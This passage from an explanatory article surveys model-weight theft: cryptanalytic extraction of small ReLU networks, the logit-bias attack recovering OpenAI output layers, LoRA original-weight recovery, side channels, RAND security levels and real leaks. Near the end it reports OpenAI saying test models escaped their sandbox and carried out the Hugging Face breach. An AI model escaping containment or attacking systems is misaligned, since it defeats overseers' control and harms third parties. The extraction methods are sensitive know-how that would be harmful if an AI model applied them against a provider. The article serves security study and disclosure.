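In a deeper network, the attacker solves for the first hidden layer's parameters this way. They can then compute that layer's outputs for any input and treat the rest as a network with one fewer layer. Carlini and colleagues had to overcome several complications to make this work.

A search along a line finds critical points from every layer, mixed together. Carlini and colleagues run the first-layer calculation on all of them, which gives a direction for each, and keep the directions that repeat. Critical points of the same first-layer unit give the same direction, while those of deeper units give directions that don't match, because the path from the input to a deeper unit depends on which earlier units are on.

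Past the first layer, the attacker can't set a unit's inputs one at a time, so they have to take small random steps and solve a system of equations. About half the units in the previous layer are off at any input, and the attacker can't learn anything there about the weights attached to those units. Each critical point therefore gives a partial list of weights, and the attacker merges lists that overlap.

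Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. A computer stores numbers to limited precision, which left an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights. By the second layer the error had grown to 10⁻⁴, which made the third layer impossible to solve. The attack fixed this by using the rough weights to predict where more critical points should be, locating the true ones with further queries, and solving again. This cut the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵.

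The sign test was the worst obstacle. It requires keeping the outputs of all the other units in a layer constant, which is generally possible only if the layers don't get wider. For a layer with more units than inputs, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. There are about a million combinations for 20 units and more than 10⁷⁷ for 256.

The table shows most of the results. Layer widths are listed from input to output, and the last column gives the largest error in any recovered weight after matching units and undoing the scaling.

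| Layer widths | Parameters | Queries | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20–20–1 | 420 | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 784–32–1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Recovering the largest network, which recognized handwritten digits, took under an hour. The recovered networks are exact copies, as useful to an attacker as the original files. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues on a network of the same shape had left weight errors as large as 0.29.

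The result also undermines secure inference, which uses encryption to let a customer run a model without seeing its weights. The encryption hides everything except the output, but for these networks the output leaks all the weights. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers in this field often assume the output leaks little about the model.

### Removing the assumptions

The 2020 attack required a known architecture, free choice of inputs, the network's full numerical output, 64-bit arithmetic and ReLU units. Carlini and colleagues considered only the ReLU requirement fundamental, and later work has tested that view on one requirement after another.

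Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to recover each unit's sign without exhaustive search. At a unit's critical point, they nudge the input in a direction that changes this unit's sum a lot and the other units' sums only a little. The change in this unit's sum reaches the output only if the unit is on, so the output should move more on that side of the critical point. The other units add noise, so the attack collects evidence from 200 critical points for each unit. The time this takes grows as a power of the network's size, whereas the time for exhaustive search doubles with every extra unit.

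Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried the sign-finding technique on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The network had eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.25 million parameters. In the five layers that depended on this technique, the first pass got three of 1,280 signs wrong, and it had marked all three as doubtful. Two faster methods handled the other layers. Finding a sign took about four minutes per unit, from which they estimate 32 minutes for the whole network on a 256-core computer. The experiment covered only the signs, so it was not a full extraction of a network that size. The target was also only 52% accurate, which is typical of this simple design, while the best image models reach 99.5% on the same test.

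#### Labels alone

Carlini and colleagues expected that returning only the top label would easily break their attack. It did break that version, but labels still contain geometric information. The inputs where two labels tie form a boundary that is flat except where a unit switches and makes it turn. If the two-unit network above returned "high" for outputs over 15 and "low" otherwise, its boundary would turn at (2, 0), A's critical point.

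A turn in the boundary is less informative than a bend in the output, because labels show only the direction of each gradient, not its length. The gradient is (7, −1) on one side of the turn and (6, −3) on the other, but an attacker who sees only labels can't distinguish (6, −3) from (2, −1). Subtracting the true gradients gives A's weights, (1, 2), while subtracting (2, −1) from (7, −1) gives (5, 0). The attacker has to find several turns caused by the same unit and combine them.

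*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported the first extraction of functionally equivalent ReLU networks from labels alone. Extracting networks with up to 100,000 parameters took several hours on a single processor core, but the work required grows exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for which the work grows only polynomially.

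Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, objecting that it assumes every unit is on about half the time. A unit that is almost always on rarely causes a turn, and if the attacker misses it, the resulting errors can make the attack infeasible. The paper proposes a repair that gives a correct copy except on inputs where one of these units is off. With ten such units, each off on one input in a thousand, the copy is right on at least 99% of inputs. It is less clear how often the problem arises. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-on units in networks with random starting weights, but never after training. Ito, Miura and Todo also call both the original attack and their own repair "entirely theoretical", because both assume that the attacker can locate turns without numerical error. More recent work, such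 as *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), attempts the label-only attack from start to finish.

#### Other kinds of network

The method needs a function with a sharp bend, such as ReLU or leaky ReLU. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, so it bends in the same place as ReLU. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, have no critical points and so give an attacker no easy place to start calculating. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say their attack can't handle smooth functions. However, they cite a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman that perfect knowledge of a sigmoid network's outputs determines its architecture and weights, up to symmetries.

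Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, slide a small grid of weights called a kernel across the image and reuse it at every position. Many also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighboring results and creates additional bends wherever two results tie for largest. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker doesn't need to know the design in advance. The weights recovered for one position are zero outside the patch that the kernel covers, so the size of the patch gives the size of the kernel. The spacing between patches shows how far the kernel moves each time, and the extra bends show how the pooling works.

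Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, using either full outputs or labels. For a small network with two convolutional layers and full outputs, the complete extraction took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. Working out the architecture took 17 seconds of that and used only queries that the attack needed anyway.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to attack ordinary layered networks by guessing the width of each layer and looking for signs of a wrong guess. If the guess is three too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. If it is too low, the sign test fails in a recognizable way. In the worked example, the output stayed at 15 on one side because the attacker knew about B and could hold it still, whereas an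 attacker who had missed B would generally have seen the output change on both sides. Shen and colleagues carried out complete attacks on a range of ReLU networks, including some with widening layers, and conclude that hiding the architecture is not a promising defense.

#### Defenses

The attack depends on tiny differences in the outputs, so rounding them is an obvious defense. According to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), rounding disrupts the original attack, but low precision can't be relied on in general because extraction has also succeeded using only labels, which are extremely rounded outputs.

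The same paper breaks TraintoDefend, the only defense researchers still believed effective against this kind of extraction. TraintoDefend trains the network to give its units similar weights, which makes it hard to sort critical points by unit. The new attack uses a sorting method designed for such similarity. The attack doesn't address limits on the number of queries, filters for suspicious queries, or noise added to the answers. An owner of a small ReLU network should therefore rely more on access controls than on changes to the network.

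### A reconstruction with inside help

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of how far label-based recovery falls short in practice. The team recovered as many weight directions as possible by cryptanalysis, then filled in the rest by training on the target's labels. This second step included estimating biases, searching for signs and fitting a new output layer.

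The imagined attacker sees only labels, but the experiments used much more. Biswas and colleagues list six points at which their program read privileged information, which it could not have obtained from labels:

- the gap between logits, to detect the boundary
- exact gradients, to refine its position
- the activations of hidden units, to sort critical points by unit
- the true weights of earlier layers, to work on deeper ones
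- a unit's true weights, to correct the scale of the recovered ones and check them
- true weights and biases, during the search for signs

For the Leaky ReLU networks, the check against the true weights also determined which recovered directions were accepted. Withholding only the logit gap, one part of this help, reduced the number of accepted directions on one ReLU network from 142 of 256 to 24.

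Even with the help, the copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers were poor. Each target had 832 hidden units in four layers. Agreement is fidelity on the test images, and the last column gives results for a network trained only on labels.

| Target | Directions accepted | Agreement, reconstruction | Agreement, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 499 of 832 | 56.40% | 50.33% |
| Leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 58.29% | 52.86% |

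The reconstructions beat distillation by about six percentage points, and by more on artificial inputs unlike the training images (about 34% against 22%). The reconstructions were made with access to the target's internals, so this comparison doesn't show that cryptanalysis would beat distillation for an outsider.

The Leaky ReLU result is more surprising because the copy disagreed with its target on four in ten images even though the program accepted 97% of the directions. Wrong signs are a likely reason. On average across the layers, only 54% of the signs were correct, little better than chance, and a unit with the right direction but the wrong sign is on exactly when it should be off.

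Some copies agreed with their targets even though parts of the parameter recovery had failed. On an easy artificial task, Biswas and colleagues made a copy with only 139 of 256 directions accepted. Fitting the output layer alone raised its agreement with the target from 14% to 100% of test inputs. In another experiment, they stopped the sign search from using the target's weights, and only 46% of its decisions were right. After the remaining steps, those copies still agreed with their targets on 99.7% of inputs on average.

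Biswas and colleagues therefore warn that matching a network's predictions does not show that its parameters have been recovered. Many different networks can classify the same easy data correctly, and the final rounds of training will find one of them even if the recovered weights are wrong. Claims of parameter recovery should be judged by comparing the recovered weights with the original ones, after allowing for symmetries.

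An attacker who only wants the behavior has little reason to solve for the parameters. On the four larger artificial targets, plain distillation also reached 100% agreement on the test inputs. In repeated runs on the artificial targets, the search for critical points alone used between 700,000 and 12 million labels per run, and it also relied on privileged access.

### Why this does not work on large language models

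Large language models violate nearly every assumption of these attacks. The attacker needs to move an input by a tiny amount in any direction, but a language model takes tokens from a fixed list. No token lies a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the attacker can't approach a critical point or take a second difference across it. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list text inputs as an open problem. The attacks may fail even on an image service if it accepts only ordinary image files, whose pixels have 256 levels.

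Transformers aren't piecewise linear. Attention multiplies queries by keys, both of which depend on the input, and passes the result through an exponential. Many language models also use smooth functions where older networks used ReLU. The output therefore curves everywhere, so a second difference is rarely zero and doesn't single out one unit. Canales-Martínez and colleagues leave extending the attack to transformers as an open problem.

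Language models' outputs are also too imprecise for this attack. In the worked example, steps of 0.001 in each direction from (2, 0) give outputs of 15.007 and 14.994, and a second difference of 0.001. If the service rounded to one decimal place, all three outputs would be 15.0 and the bend would be undetectable. Language models commonly run in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps two to four significant digits, and many services return only sampled text. Errors also compound with depth. In the 2020 attack, they grew a hundredfold from the first layer to the second before correction, and a large language model has dozens of layers.

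A model's size would be a problem even without the other obstacles. Extracting the 100,480-parameter network took about 30 queries per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 2 trillion queries, roughly 130,000 times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese laboratories. The actual total could be higher, because the work per unit grows with the width of the network.

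These are obstacles to known methods, and nobody has proved that a language model's outputs conceal its weights. The assumptions about signs, labels and architecture looked like protection in 2020, but later work has weakened or removed them for small networks. Each advance still relied on sharp bends and freely chosen numerical inputs, however, and a transformer that reads text has neither. An attacker can still learn about the transformer's last layer without finding any bends, because that layer is linear.

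## Recovering part of a large language model through its interface

A transformer's last step is linear. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector g, and an output matrix W converts it into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W g

The length of the hidden vector, h, is the model's width, which is usually much smaller than its vocabulary. The smallest of the original Llama models has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so at most 4,096 of its 32,000 logits are independent. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this redundancy to recover the output matrices of two OpenAI models. This was the first time anyone had extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model by querying it.

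### Finding the width and the matrix

Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2. The rows of W are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (1, 1) for "sat" and (2, −1) for "ran". Three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | cat | dog | sat | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

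The attacker sees only the logits. The third row equals the first plus twice the second, and the logits for any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two rows. The table's rank (its number of independent rows) therefore stays at 2, which is the model's width, however many prompts the attacker adds.

In a real model, rounding errors mean that no row is an exact combination of the others. Singular value decomposition (SVD) handles this by splitting a table into independent directions and giving each one a size. The first h sizes are large and the rest are close to zero, so the attacker can find h from where the sizes drop. The attack needs slightly more than h full lists of logits. Carlini and colleagues tested six open-weight models and found the width to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model's hidden vectors use only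 757 directions.

The logits also give W, but in different coordinates. In the toy model, the attacker can use the first two rows of logits as the columns of a new matrix, whose rows are (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). This matrix equals W × G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). In the new coordinates, the third prompt's hidden vector is (1, 2) instead of (5, 5), and multiplying the new matrix by it gives the same four logits. The attacker doesn't know G, and any other invertible matrix would fit the logits equally well.

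To measure the error on the open models, Carlini and colleagues chose the G that best aligned the recovered matrix with the true one. The typical error in a weight was then between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2 × 10⁻² for a matrix of random starting weights.

For a model of width 4,096, G has about 16.8 million unknown entries. Most transformers rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last step, so the hidden vectors lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains how fitting that ellipsoid determines W up to a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. An attacker cannot recover the rotation from the outputs, because rotating the hidden vectors and adjusting W to match leaves every logit unchanged. Khilar confirmed the result on a toy model of width 64. Carlini and colleagues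 also proved that recovery up to a rotation is possible, but they had an efficient method only for recovery up to G.

### How the interface exposed the logits

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a "logit bias", to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word or keep the output in a certain format.

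The weakness came from offering these options together. A customer could use the bias to push unlikely tokens into the top five, read their log-probabilities and correct for the known bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the log-probability of every token. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant that is the same for every token in an answer, so comparing tokens with one another canceled the constant.

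OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that all five recovered widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

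Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole matrix only for ada and babbage, with typical errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴ after alignment. They later deleted the data. They did not extract the other three matrices because they wanted to protect the weights. Some later papers overstate the result. For example, *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) gives $2,000 as the cost of extracting GPT-4's matrix, but that estimate was for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

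Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 lists of outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096 because corrupted outputs would push the estimate up and widths are traditionally powers of two, though the second reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. They also reasoned that most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. Its total could be much higher if it activated only some of its parameters at a time.

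Finlayson and colleagues also found that once an attacker has recovered the directions, about h of the logits in a new answer determine all the others. They estimated that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this cuts the number of calls needed for a full list from 20,000 to 800. A copier who wants full probabilities for distillation could therefore save a lot of money by recovering the directions first.

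Customers can use the same directions to monitor changes to a provider's service. Even neighboring training checkpoints of one small open model had distinguishable sets of directions. If a service's logits change but the directions don't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Finlayson and colleagues thought these benefits outweighed the harm and recommended that providers leave the interface as it was.

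### What the providers changed

Google and OpenAI responded to the attack by limiting customers' ability to use logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. According to a blog post by Carlini's team, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had the idea in 2020, realized in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces, and warned the affected companies that December. Google introduced its changes after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

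The changes meant the attack needed more queries, but it was still possible. With logit bias alone, an attacker can adjust a token's bias until the token becomes the model's top choice, which shows how far its logit was below the highest one. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the original attack, and was somewhat less precise. Removing logit bias would be more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, though Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might leak the same information.

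Some of these options were still available after 2024. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface as offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, which was enough to find other tokens' log-probabilities with repeated queries. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's interface still exposed top log-probabilities. Its tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both old models by then, so they don't establish what OpenAI exposes for its newest models.

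An owner can also change the logits to hide the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding fake directions filled with random noise, which was too weak to affect its predictions much. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes other small changes to the logits for the same purpose.

Adding random noise to each logit protects the matrix better than it protects the width. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. But the drop in the singular values still gave the right width even when the noise was as large as the logits, a level that would make the answers useless to honest customers.

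### One layer out of many

The recovered matrix is a small part of a large model. In Llama 2 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million of the model's 6.7 billion parameters (2%). In the 65-billion-parameter version of the original Llama, it makes up 0.4% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer.

An attacker who knows W can work back from the logits to the hidden vectors that the last transformer block outputs, in the coordinates set by G. Recovering that block would also require knowing its inputs, which depend on all the earlier blocks. The blocks are also nonlinear, so counting independent directions no longer works. Carlini's team wrote that their attack would "probably not" extend to the entire model, at least not directly.

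Khilar reported in June 2026 that nobody had extended the attack past one layer, and argued that many of the parameters below that layer can't be recovered from outputs. In one toy model, the inputs to a block used only 8 of 64 possible directions. Of the 2,048 parameters in the block's first matrix, 1,792 (87.5%) acted only on the unused directions, so they could change without altering any output.

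This argument gives an owner less protection than it seems to, because an attacker who only wants to run the model doesn't need the true values of parameters that never affect an output. The 87.5% figure also follows from the choice of 8 directions, and Khilar leaves the question open for realistic models.

An attacker who can query a block directly can learn much more about it. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) studied the feed-forward part of a transformer block, which contains a large share of the model's parameters. This part typically uses smooth functions, which have no sharp bends, but its output still curves. The curvature at any point mixes contributions from the individual hidden units, and each contribution depends on the direction of that unit's input weights. Different outputs give different mixtures, which they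 used to separate the directions.

Hasan and Vassilev tested small image-recognizing transformers whose blocks took 64 numbers as input. With 8,193 queries, the recovered directions had an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the smooth function. These figures correspond to angles of about 23 and 20 degrees, which is far from exact recovery. They then fitted the block's remaining parameters to further queries and put the reconstructed block into the original classifier. The modified classifier agreed with the original on more than 92% of images, but only that block had been replaced.

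This attack needs an interface that accepts any list of numbers as a block's input and returns the block's raw output. A company could create such an interface by splitting a model between several computers and exposing the connection between them, but a chatbot's text interface doesn't allow this access. The number of queries grows with the square of the input size. For an input of 4,096 numbers, one set of measurements on one block would take about 34 million queries.

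The November 2026 survey *From Models to Services* still uses the 2024 attack as its example of exact extraction from a language model. None of the later work described here recovers a deeper layer of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface.

### Does the recovered layer help to build a clone?

Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, claim to turn the recovered layer into a working copy of the whole model. They used fewer than 10,000 queries to recover the output matrix of distilGPT-2, a small open-weight model with six transformer blocks. They then kept this matrix fixed and trained new blocks to match distilGPT-2's output probabilities. This second step was distillation, so it recovered none of the original blocks' parameters.

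The recovered part was an unusually large share of the model because distilGPT-2 is so small. The copy's six blocks, which distillation produced, have about 7.1 million parameters each, or about 42.5 million of its 81.2 million. The token matrix accounts for nearly all the rest, close to half of the model, compared with 2% in Llama 2 7B. The attack also assumed that each answer contained more logits than the model's width, without rounding or noise. For distilGPT-2 that means at least 769 logits, whereas OpenAI's interface returned five log-probabilities.

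Gharami and colleagues emphasize that the copy's hidden vectors had a cosine similarity of 97.6% to the target's, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the target's own hidden vectors are for unrelated prompts. They also report that the copy's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was only 7.3% higher than the target's. But the target's perplexity was 1,826, equivalent to choosing evenly among 1,826 tokens. Models of this size normally score well below 100 on such text, so the test may have been faulty.

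The KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities was 15.66, which the paper calls low. Swapping two unlikely labels in the BMW example gave a divergence of 0.07. If 15.66 is an ordinary per-token average, the copy's probabilities for the target's likely tokens were typically millions of times too small. These results don't support the claim of a high-fidelity copy.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the recovered matrix helped. Gharami and colleagues varied the number of blocks from four to eight, but every copy used the matrix, and they didn't train one from scratch on the same outputs for comparison.

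### When the target began as a public model

The attack is much easier if the owner built the model from a public one. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) studies text classifiers made by adding a private output layer to a public language model such as BERT. If the owner trains only the new layer, the attacker can run the public part and compute the exact hidden vector for any text. The service returns the output for that text, so the layer's weights are the only unknowns in a set of linear equations.

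BERT-base has a width of 768, so the attacker must find 768 weights and a bias for each label. With 769 queries, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues built a copy that agreed with a film-review classifier on every test input. The attacker knows the hidden vectors in this case, so the coordinates are not ambiguous. The attack also works with ordinary sentences, so the queries look like normal use.

However, classifiers built this way are often poor. The one above was right on only 75% of reviews, while a version whose owner had also fine-tuned the BERT layers reached 91%. Fine-tuning changes the hidden vectors, so the public model gives the attacker only an approximation of them. Against the fine-tuned version, the same attack achieved 83% agreement on film reviews. On the harder task of judging how two sentences relate, which has three possible answers, agreement fell to 44%.

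For classifiers fine-tuned from a public model, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues first distilled the target and then solved for its last layer using the distilled copy's hidden vectors. Unlike Gharami and colleagues, they compared this method with distillation alone on the same queries. With several thousand queries or more, solving for the last layer increased the copy's agreement with the target in 15 of 18 cases, by up to about 4 percentage points. With only one or two thousand queries, distillation alone was usually better.

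Publishing several versions of a private model can expose the original too. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, studied versions made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices, B and A. The owner can then publish the sum:

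W′ = W + B A

The correction has a low rank, so it contains far fewer independent numbers than W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together have about 131,000 entries, while W has 16.8 million. An attacker can't separate W from the correction using a single published version, but can recover W from several, because they share the same W and each differs from it by only a low-rank matrix. Horwitz and colleagues start from the average of the versions, estimate each version's correction with SVD, subtract the corrections to get a better estimate of W, and repeat.

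Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion almost perfectly from five versions downloaded from an online marketplace. For the language model Mistral-7B, they used 12 versions that they had trained to follow instructions, or eight that they had also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. With the eight, the mean squared error was typically about 10⁻²², compared with 10⁻¹¹ for a simple average of the versions. The recovery took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards and undid the training on comparisons, which developers commonly use to make models safer.

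The method requires the weights of every version, so it doesn't work through a query interface. It also doesn't work on models whose owners fine-tuned all the weights freely. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family whose owner had released several LoRA versions while keeping the original private. They also knew of no defense, and an owner can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A developer who wants to keep an original model private should therefore avoid publishing several LoRA versions of it.

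## Theft of the stored weights, and how exact the stolen copy must be

None of the attacks described so far gives an outsider all the parameters of a large language model. Distillation trains new parameters, the cryptanalytic attacks work only on small networks, and the attack on OpenAI's interface recovered only the output matrix. The full set is stored on the servers that run the model, and copying it from there is the only demonstrated way to get every parameter of a model this large.

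*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), explains why the weights are an attractive target. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights file. The owner can't monitor or restrict what the thief then does with the model.

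### Measuring the hardware

In principle, an attacker could also recover weights by measuring the power use or electromagnetic radiation of the chip that runs the model. Both depend slightly on the numbers the chip is processing, a leak that engineers call a side channel. The attacker records the radiation while the chip processes known inputs, predicts the radiation that each possible value of a weight would produce, and keeps the value whose prediction best matches the recordings.

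*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network this way. The team ran the network on a small Nvidia computer and held a probe right at the chip. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of recordings needed, while an earlier attack, BarraCUDA, needed millions. To isolate one weight, the team set the inputs to the neighboring weights to zero. An attacker can't do this with a language model, because it converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first of these calculations.

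Horvath and colleagues also tried the attack on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, running on a desktop graphics card. They placed the antenna a meter away, behind glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights that the chip combines in one step, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After two million recordings, the true value ranked first in one matrix. In two others, four and eleven wrong values ranked above it. Without knowing the other seven weights, an attacker could need up to 18 trillion guesses for each weight. The researchers say that the long-distance attack isn't yet practical and that extracting a whole model remains a challenge.

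An attacker would need far fewer weights if the owner made the model by fine-tuning a public one with LoRA, because only the small LoRA correction is secret. But nobody has yet recovered even a full LoRA correction from a language model by measurement. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026) is about recovering the model's output and the user's prompts, not the weights.

According to RAND, many experts consider it infeasible to leak a large model's full weights through a side channel, because the weights are so large and the channel is so slow. A side channel could still reveal a short secret, such as the key that decrypts the stored weights, but the attacker would also have to copy the encrypted file.

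### Routes to the file

RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine categories, after interviewing 32 experts and searching the public record of real attacks. Four categories cover fairly ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access-control system, and going around it, for example by finding a forgotten backup. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI software, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and people whom the attacker bribes, extorts or plants in the company.

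An attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses, so strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A breach at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

The list also includes distillation and extraction through queries. In 2024 the experts' views on extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Results published since then support those who doubted that whole language models could be extracted this way.

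RAND then defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop. The levels are cumulative, and the last column lists only a few of the measures each one adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
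| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly controlled access, through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output rate built into the hardware; encryption of weights during use; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

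In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The levels fit the voluntary safety policies in which some developers tie security to a model's capabilities.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether an owner must limit access to the low tens of people. They widely agreed that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, was valuable, though it was not ready for large-scale use at the time.

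### What has leaked so far

In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared for download on the message board 4chan, a week after Meta began taking requests for access from researchers. In January 2024, a model named Miqu-1-70B appeared online. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed that an employee of an early customer leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version" of an old Mistral model. The Mistral leaker had legitimate access and did not need to break in, and the same is probably true of whoever leaked LLaMA.

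Quantizing a model rounds its weights to fewer bits, so the leaked Mistral file did not contain the exact original weights. It was still very useful. The Decoder reported that it was the strongest open-source model in most tests and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it.

Other incidents involved know-how or source code. In early 2023, an intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where the company's staff discussed their work. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder is not believed to have reached training data or algorithms. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to publish them, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were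 unaffected.

A competitor could use this material to build a better model, but would still have to pay for the training. Know-how is also harder to secure than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that it is spread across code, documents and people, and that some of it can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation.

Someone can also use a model without permission and without having its weights. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group had been using Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview since its release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. An owner who discovers this kind of access can shut it off, but can't recall copied weights.

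The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was not a confirmed theft of weights either. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI said models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and carried out the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

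None of these cases is a confirmed break-in that took a leading developer's weights, but that is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. RAND warns that advanced intruders often go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said most of the state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### How much of the file a thief needs

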